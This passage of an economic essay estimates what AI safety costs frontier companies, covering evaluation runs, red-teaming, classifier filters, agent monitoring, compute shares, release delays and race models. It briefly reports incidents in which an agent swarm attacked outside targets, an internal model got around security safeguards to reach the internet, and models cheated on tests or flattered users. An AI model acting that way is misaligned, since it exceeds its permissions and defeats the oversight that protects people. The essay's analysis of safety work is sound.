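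A frontier company would hardly notice such sums, since Anthropic took in $20,000 about every nine seconds in the third quarter. But the costs add up, because *EarlyEval* describes development cycles with dozens of runs, and some benchmarks repeat every task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks studied in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, or 445 in total. A company that ran 50 benchmarks 40 times each would spend $1m at $500 a run and $40m at $20,000 a run.

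Safety testing can need far more attempts than that, because the tester is often looking for something rare. If a fault appears in a fraction p of a model's runs, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 30,000 runs for a fault that appears once in 10,000. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on a replay of world events, reports costs of about $50 a run for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost $1.5m to $4.5m, and the company would have to pay again to test its next model.

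Those are the prices an outsider pays. If a developer's own cost is 15% of the price, as Anthropic's is on average, it would spend about $700,000 instead of $4.5m, provided the chips are available.

Testers can also save computing by ending runs early. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, the method saved a lot of computing while largely preserving the agents' scores and rankings. It should help less with finding rare faults, because an agent may do something dangerous late in a run that had looked ordinary.

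### Paying people to look for faults

Most of the cost of human red-teaming is wages or prizes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic ran a bounty programme but did not publish the total it paid. At an assumed $200 an hour, the time would be worth about $350,000. If each attempt produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $8,000 at Anthropic's list price of $20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5.

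Faults also become more expensive to find as a system improves. Red-teamers found 13 serious faults in 695,000 attempts against an earlier version of the filters, or one in every 53,000. Against the final version, they found one in 198,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because they found so few faults, but at the assumed wage, and if attempts took about the same time in both exercises, the cost of finding a serious fault rose from perhaps $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars.

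Some of this work does not appear in the company's accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also red-teamed versions of the filters, and taxpayers presumably paid their staff.

### Screening every request

Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are the best-documented case of a safeguard's running cost. A classifier is a model that reads text and returns a score instead of an answer. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples written to match a "constitution", a list of what is and is not allowed.

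To estimate the compute overhead of the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) took 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and calculated how many tokens each classifier would read and write. The output classifier writes nothing, which lowers the overhead because reading a token takes much less chip time than writing one. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) still puts the overhead at a substantial 23.7%, and cites Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for the successor.

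Most of the saving came from no longer reading everything with an expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a two-stage system, in which a small classifier reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The cost per exchange is then

cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check.

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so using both cost about 43% (33% + 10%) as much as using the large one for all traffic.

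They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already calculates as it writes its answer. A probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The first check now added almost no computation, and the probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic, so the total was about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

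The table applies the margin formula to each version. Cunningham and colleagues give the computing costs relative to the earlier system, and the overheads are based on the earlier system adding 23.7%.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Overhead on serving | Points lost at 85% margin | Points lost at 33% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 23.7% | 3.6 | 15.9 |
| One large classifier for everything | 150% | 35.6% | 5.3 | 23.8 |
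| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 6.6% | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The overheads are approximate, because the earlier system in the 2026 comparison was not identical to the one published in 2025, and the models they protected also differed. But the 0.8% overhead is close to Anthropic's estimate of 1%.

A company with OpenAI's 2025 margin would have lost nearly half of it to the first version and very little to the last. This kind of research also saves more money at larger scale. If the filters had covered everything Anthropic served in the first half of 2026, the drop from 23.7% to 0.8% would have saved about $550m, enough to pay for a great deal of work on better filters.

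A filter also costs money when it blocks harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues put refusals at 0.38% of traffic for the 2025 version and 0.05% for the new one. If revenue fell in proportion, those rates would have cost Anthropic about $65m and $9m in the third quarter. The real losses could be lower, because subscribers pay the same fee after a refusal and some blocked requests are dangerous. They could also be higher if annoyed customers leave.

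These filters cover only one group of dangers. A company that also screens for others, such as help with cyberattacks, needs more filters. Ten filters that each cost as much as the new one, with no savings from sharing, would add about 8% to the cost of serving.

Specialised chips might reduce the price of filters again. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for the small models that run alongside a large one, including filters. They found that an Nvidia B300 serving a small model to a few users used 391 to 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic requires. They expect their chip to judge a request in a millisecond or less, nearly 40 times faster than the B300. The chip exists only as a simulated design. Electricity is a small part of what a chip costs to run, so any large saving would have to come from needing fewer or cheaper chips.

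### Watching agents at work

A safeguard has to process much more material when an agent works for hours than it does in a chat. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every customer request in which the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI described the computing cost only as "significant".

A monitor's cost depends as much on its design as on its size. Like the agent, a monitor can store its earlier results so that it doesn't have to reread the whole record at every step, but this takes extra memory.

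Anthropic monitors the AI agents its staff use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company published in September, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but human reviewers see only the 50 or so most urgent. Assuming each takes two hours to review, that is 100 hours a week, or fewer than three full-time staff, so nearly all of the cost that grows with use is computing.

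This monitoring grows with the amount of research that Anthropic hands to its agents, not with its sales. If the company books the cost as research, it does not affect gross margin, however large it becomes.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a rare direct measurement of how much computing goes to safety. Safety work used an estimated 6% of research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The total excludes chips that serve customers.

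Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. IT之家 reports that it excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable, as well as the computing used for safety classifiers. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort. For example, a researcher can spend a month reading transcripts and use hardly any computing.

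Safety's share of chips in one week is weak evidence of its share over a year. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a company's 100 research chips, and the company then adds 50 chips for a training run. Safety's share drops from 6% to 4% with no cut to safety work. A week of heavy testing before a release would raise the share. Anthropic also did the sorting itself, and no outsider has checked it.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing used in research done by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's agents devote a larger share of their computing to safety than its research as a whole does. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, in which case it would not measure safety work at all.

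If between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of nearly $10bn went on research, 6% of that would be roughly $300m to $450m for the quarter, or $1.2bn to $1.8bn a year. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it assumes that the July week was typical. It would equal roughly 2% to 3% of revenue, before the salaries of safety staff and the cost of filters. The test runs priced above would cost far less, so most of the money presumably goes on research experiments.

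The cost of the filters is harder to pin down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer an invented example of what a company might disclose:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, safety and other non-capabilities research takes about 6% of all research computing, the same as Anthropic's figure. But the classifiers use about a fifth as much computing as serving customers does, which is closer to the 2025 filters than to their successor. At Anthropic's third-quarter spending, 4% would be about $400m, and a 1% overhead on serving would be about $25m. Both estimates could be wrong, since a company may run many filters and monitors, and Anthropic has not published the total.

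Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google would require a common method, which Anthropic acknowledges does not yet exist. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for every frontier company to report regularly how it divides its computing, and for outside auditors to check the reports.

The categories would need defining first. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that companies could relabel work to meet a target. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as something else. Anthropic also tends to count mixed work as capabilities research, so a rival could report a much higher safety percentage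 for the same work by counting more of it as safety.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote Cunningham's paper on the cheaper filters.

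The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that capacity tripled every year, as the company's computing bill has recently, the same amount would be less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. The 20% is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of the research computing in use that week.

### Staff, access and chips

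OpenAI's team lacked chips even though the company was spending billions on them, so a large budget does not guarantee that safety staff get what they need. Anthropic has had to ration its effort too. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" safety projects from 15 May to 30 September because it had put the resources into another safety goal that it thought would do more good. It did not say whether those resources were people, chips or both. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, so a shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation.

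Outside testers can struggle to afford evaluations whose cost would be negligible for a frontier company. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* decided against a run that would have cost $20,000. *The Price of Progress* argues that costs like these are prohibitive for academics and have shifted the work to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which keep some of their data private. *FutureSim* ran the most expensive models through subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and says that paying by the token could have cost ten times as much.

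A developer could remove this obstacle by letting testers use its models for free, which would cost it perhaps 15 cents per dollar of list price. Outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records unless the company agrees. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. Such an arrangement would mostly require staff time and carry some risk that secrets leak.

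Safety work competes with development of the next model most directly for chips. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 12%, the share left for other research would fall from 94% to 88%, a cut of about 6%. Computing is growing fourfold a year, which would make up that cut in about 17 days. By this measure, the doubling would delay the company's model development by about that long.

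OpenAI accepted a delay of similar length when it paused some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. OpenAI expected to spend $50bn on computing in 2026, or about $1.9bn every two weeks. If the paused training used a tenth of OpenAI's chips and those chips all stood idle, the pause wasted about $190m of computing. If OpenAI used the chips for other work, it wasted much less computing and mainly lost time.

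## What it costs to delay or restrict a release

Holding back a finished model costs more in the short run than pausing the training of a future one, because customers would already be paying to use the finished model.

### The price of a 30-day wait

For a company that has a model ready and decides to wait,

cost of delay = revenue lost − serving costs saved − what the freed capacity earns elsewhere + lasting loss of customers.

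A company that delays a release loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, since its old models stay on sale. The delay also frees the chips that would have served the new model. If the company can stop paying for those chips, it saves their cost. Otherwise, it can look for other uses for them. The lasting loss is the profit from customers who move to a rival during the delay and stay there.

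MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.95bn, or about $185m a day. If a new model would add 20% to that, or $37m a day, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $1.1bn in revenue. The table shows the cost of that delay at Anthropic's 85% gross margin and at the 33% reported for OpenAI in 2025, excluding any lasting loss of customers.

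| What happens to the freed chips | Cost at 85% margin | Cost at 33% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops paying for them | $0.94bn | $0.37bn |
| Researchers use them and get 70 cents of value per dollar | $0.99bn | $0.59bn |
| They stand idle and the company still pays | $1.11bn | $1.11bn |

The chips make little difference to the cost of waiting at the high margin, because serving the new model would have cost only $167m. At the low margin, a contract the company cannot get out of triples the cost of waiting.

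The middle row is the most realistic for a frontier company in 2026, which has plenty of research to run on spare chips. But Anthropic also rents some capacity at short notice and, as Nolan reported, pays significantly more for it. If the chips for the new model cost twice the average and the company could cancel their rental, it would save $333m, and the wait would cost $0.78bn.

These figures hold only if the next model still arrives on time. If the delay also pushes back later models, the company loses 30 days of the extra revenue from each of them. Holding back only the public release need not delay later models, because the company's own researchers can use the finished model in the meantime.

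The lasting loss of customers is the hardest term to estimate, and it could easily be the largest. If customers worth 1% of revenue left for a year, Anthropic would lose about $570m of gross profit, and at 1.6% the loss would equal the $0.94bn cost of the wait itself. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is weak evidence of how readily customers leave, because stronger rival models were only one possible cause. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention on Anthropic's Fable model and claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

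Restricting a release costs less than delaying it. Suppose vetted businesses would provide 60% of the new model's extra revenue. Selling only to them for 30 days would lose the other 40%, which is about $0.38bn in profit at the 85% margin, and the company would also have to pay for the staff time spent on vetting. The company could instead sell to everyone but block a subject, such as finding weaknesses in software. If that subject accounted for 5% of the extra revenue, a 30-day block would cost less than $50m.

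### Rent that the company owes anyway

A company with a long contract for chips owes the same rent whether it releases the model today or in 30 days, so the rent is not a cost of the delay. The commitment raises the cost in the last row of the table only because it removes a saving. Adding the month's rent of $167m to the $1.11bn of lost revenue would count the same money twice, since part of that revenue would have paid the rent.

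Rent can still limit how long a company is able to wait. A developer might owe $300m a month, earn $200m a month from its old models and have $250m in the bank. If a new model would raise its revenue to $350m a month, each month of delay costs it $150m in revenue, whatever the rent is. But the developer also uses up $100m of its cash each month it waits, so it cannot pay all its bills in the third month. Its managers might release a model they have doubts about to avoid bankruptcy.

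Anthropic was far from that position in 2026. At the end of September, before its share offering, it had $146.6bn available, more than 130 times the revenue lost in the 30-day example.

### Release now and patch later

Software companies often release products with known faults and fix them afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) explains why this can be profitable. Once a company has written a patch, it can repair every copy at almost no extra cost, just as it can produce more copies. Patching is therefore mostly a fixed cost, and the cost per customer falls as the market grows. This gives the company a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later, when it has more customers.

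In an invented example, each customer brings in a dollar of profit a day, and fixing a fault before release would take 30 days. A patch costs $10m however many customers there are, while recalling a physical product costs $50 per customer.

| | 100,000 customers | 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by waiting 30 days | $3m | $30m |
| Cost of patching software later | $10m | $10m |
| Cost of recalling a physical product later | $5m | $50m |

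In the small market, both companies do better by waiting. In the large market, the manufacturer still does better by waiting, but the software company makes $20m more by releasing the faulty product and patching it. The table does not include any harm the fault does before the fix arrives.

Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One plausible reason is that customers gain more from early use than they pay for, so the seller has too little reason to hurry. This finding is reassuring about faults that mainly inconvenience a product's buyers, but much less so about a model that helps one person attack another, because the victim gains nothing from the early release.

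In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor to the model and found that the firm with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would. That firm's product has more bugs at first, but the firm also spends more on patches. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the leading developer has a strong reason to release early and fix problems afterwards.

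Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, which makes them easier to patch than ordinary software. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed it. An AI company can change a filter or go back to an older version of a model for every customer at once. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and the company withdrew it within days.

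A company that hosts its software for customers also bears more of the cost of defects than one that leaves customers to run it themselves, according to *Patching the Cloud*. This doesn't necessarily make the company more cautious, because it can fix the defects faster.

### Faults that a patch cannot fix

Patching works when the company can find the fault and change every copy of the model before anyone suffers serious harm. Excessive flattery met these conditions, and so does a newly discovered trick for getting past a filter if the company notices it soon enough. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors and found that a vendor's patching time depended on its rivals and on vendors in other markets with the same flaw. AI companies may influence one another's patching times in a similar way, since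 a trick that works on one model often works on others.

A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer change the copies other people have. It can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one and remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same result, so even a company that intends to keep its weights private may have to delay a model until its security is good enough.

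In other cases, the harm is done before the patch arrives. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that person still has them after the developer improves the filter. If a model has an unwanted tendency that its developer doesn't understand, such as cheating on tests, the developer may have no reliable patch. Retraining might remove the tendency or only make it harder to detect.

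The company has to compare the cost of waiting with the expected harm from faults like these. Suppose a 30-day wait costs $0.94bn and would remove a 1% chance of $100bn of damage. The expected damage is $1bn, so waiting is slightly better for society. But if the company would pay for only $10bn of the damage, its own expected loss is $100m, and releasing the model immediately is far more profitable.

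Some harm could also occur before release. In the episode that worried Dario Amodei most in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to its task. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the economic damage was minimal, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Delaying a model's public release does not reduce this danger if the developer's staff are already running the model at full scale.

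### When shutdowns became expensive for nuclear plants

Safety seems bound to suffer when stopping to check is expensive. The American nuclear industry is a useful test because its plants cost a great deal to build and little to run. An owner that shuts down a reactor loses most of the revenue and saves very little.

Price-regulated utilities once owned nearly all American reactors, and regulators let them recover much of their costs from customers. In the late 1990s, many states began opening their electricity markets to competition, and utilities then sold about half the reactors to independent companies, which earned money only by selling power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to keep the reactors running.

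The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, avoids attributing changes that happened at both groups to the sales. Her safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

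An example with invented numbers suggests why. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs its owner about $29m. If $2m of maintenance makes such a shutdown ten percentage points less likely, it saves the independent owner an expected $2.9m and is worth doing. A utility that could recover four-fifths of the loss from its customers would save only about $0.6m, so it might skip the maintenance.

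By the same reasoning, testing an AI model before release is worth more when interruptions are expensive. If a fault would force Anthropic to withdraw the model in the earlier example for 30 days, at a cost of $0.94bn, then tests that cut the chance of this by five percentage points would be worth $47m. At the 33% margin, and if Anthropic could avoid the serving costs during the withdrawal, the same tests would be worth only $18m.

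But the owner of an expensive plant also has a reason to put off a planned shutdown. In 2001 the American nuclear regulator wanted the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut it down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator negotiated a delay until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

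An AI company with high fixed costs therefore has good reason to spend money on safety but little reason to delay a release for it, so it should prefer tests that run alongside development. Hausman's result also depends on a regulator with inspectors at every plant and the power to close one. An AI company would have much less reason to look for serious faults beforehand if it expected to keep selling a model after someone found one. Hausman could not measure the effect on the worst accidents, because they are too rare to appear in her data.

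### Amodei's proposal to slow down

*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June 2026, just after confidentially submitting the draft papers for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown him what poorly controlled systems might do.

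Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and needed government support, presumably because competition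 law restricts agreements between rivals.

Anthropic took the same position in its October filing. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But as Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally and thought any further slowing had to cover the whole industry.

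The cost-of-delay formula shows why a company would take this view. When one company waits alone, some of its customers go to a rival and may not return. When every company waits, customers have no better model to move to, so the lasting loss largely disappears. Companies may also lose less revenue during the delay, because customers keep paying for the old models and competition puts less pressure on their prices. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

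### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

A month after the filing, Anthropic slowed some of its work on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a federal law and described steps the company had already taken. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

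Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down weakens them against competitors.

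Neither has published what the delays cost. The pause in releases is probably the most expensive of Anthropic's measures in the short run, because it affects finished models. By the earlier calculation, the pause would cost about $0.94bn a month if the models it held back would have added 20% to revenue, and about $240m a month if they would have added 5%.

Delaying pre-training loses no sales until the new model would have gone on sale. Suppose that model would add $37m a day in sales. If it reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $1.3bn of gross profit. If researchers use the time well enough that the model is only three days late, the loss is less than $100m. The chips meant for pre-training can serve customers or run experiments in the meantime. Some of the staff time is productive too, since the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its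 internal systems.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offering price of $83 the week before, but The Straits Times reported that they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the price may have risen for unrelated reasons, but it does count against the idea that any voluntary delay would send the shares down.

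### Critics of the plan

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two claims concern different kinds of delay, since a product can reach customers six weeks late while the research behind later models loses almost no time. But if Lifland is right, this delay could cost Anthropic over a billion dollars and still do little to slow the development of dangerous systems.

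Lifland expects more from the waiting period, although it may not reduce immediate sales. Anthropic's pledge restricts only the company's own research. Lifland projects how much waits of different lengths would delay two milestones if companies applied them throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
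|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The projection for the longer wait also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. He would still prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

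Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

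Amodei argues that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of the technology. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement over a pause is mostly about how long safety research needs, because American companies might be able to wait a year or two without losing their lead, but no company or country can wait many years alone.

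Other critics doubt that Anthropic will accept serious costs. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share offering. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, because banks accept supervisors only under threat of heavy fines. He writes that evaluators paid as much as Anthropic's own staff would depend on money from Anthropic's funders, and that those paid far less would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

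Anthropic's delays in November partly answer this criticism, since it held back products it could have sold. That month, which was also the month of the share offering, METR published the awkward finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But Anthropic can end its delays whenever it likes, and METR cannot extend them. Amodei's proposed law would address this by letting the government block both the commercial release and the internal use of models that present an unacceptable risk.

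Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it has sometimes done so and sometimes not. He also thinks that Anthropic's strategy leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices but also to race faster towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade, partly because a company in second place can still set an example on safety.

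In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that nobody has defined what slowing down would mean or how to enforce it. The cost depends on the method. Holding back releases cuts revenue immediately. Lifland favours a cap on the computing used for AI research, which would slow later models but leave current ones on sale. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company under such a cap could rent its research chips to them, so its profit would probably rise at first.

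## How profits, rivals and debt change the will to pay for safety

Anthropic could easily afford its delays of November 2026, but a company that can pay for safety may not want to. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in September 2023 the company promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Investors then valued it at about $4bn. It dropped the promise in February 2026, in a quarter when its revenue was $4.7bn, and replaced it with published goals on which it grades itself.

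### What a high margin puts at stake

Suppose a safety programme makes a scandal less likely but also slows the company down. A company that cares only about profit should pay for the programme if

p × a > b + K ÷ (m × R),

where p is the reduction in the chance of a scandal, a is the share of revenue that a scandal would drive away, b is the share the company would lose to rivals by moving more slowly, K is the cost of the programme, m is the gross margin and R is annual revenue.

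Suppose a $100m programme cuts the chance of a scandal by five percentage points, and the scandal would cost the company 10% of a year's revenue. The left side, the expected revenue saved, is 0.5%. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue and 85% margin, the last term, which covers the programme's cost, is 0.17%, so the programme is worth buying if it loses the company less than about 0.33% of revenue to rivals. At a company with the same margin and a hundredth of the revenue, the last term is 17%, and the programme could not pay for itself.

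For a rich company, the cost of safety hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether customers react more strongly to scandals or to the company falling behind its rivals. A higher margin does not change which matters more, because it increases the losses from both in the same proportion.

A scandal can be expensive. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reportedly got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and reported it to the White House. Fortune (2026) described this as the trigger for a government order against Anthropic, and suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

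### Hesitant buyers and people who buy nothing

Even without rivals, a company may buy less safety than its own customers want. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1975. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its most hesitant buyers will accept. It therefore improves its product if

number of buyers × value of the improvement to the marginal buyer > cost,

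where the marginal buyer is the one closest to leaving. For the buyers as a group, the improvement is worthwhile if the same holds for the value to the average buyer. Prices don't reveal that average, because a keen customer and a hesitant one pay the same.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 business customers that each pay $1m a year. A system for detecting stolen accounts would cost it $30m a year. The system is worth $50,000 a year to each of 800 committed customers and $10,000 to each of 200 hesitant ones, or $42m in total. But the company can raise its price by only $10,000 without losing the hesitant customers. That would bring in $10m, less than the system costs, so the company would not buy it. If the hesitant customers cared most about security, the company might buy more security than the average customer wanted.

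Selling the system as an option would solve this problem, since the committed customers would pay up to $40m for it. But suppose the system would also prevent $500m of harm to people who buy nothing from the company. That harm appears in neither calculation, and nobody has a commercial reason to buy an option that protects only strangers. A higher margin doesn't help, because the company can still raise its price by only $10,000.

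Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. About 30% of the document covers risks, including rogue agents and lost jobs, but Anthropic presents them as possible costs to itself. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second statement on harm to everyone else, and notes that shareholders could eventually bear the cost of such harm too.

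Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can count harms that Spence's monopolist would ignore, but the law sets no weight for those harms. Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit duties may conflict with its financial interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

### A race in which safety costs time

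Spence's monopolist cannot lose customers to a faster rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), by contrast, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, a race only one can win.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who finishes first much more than cutting corners on safety does.

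Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each has a 1 ÷ n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gains ε ÷ μ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

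(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals make each team less careful because it is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

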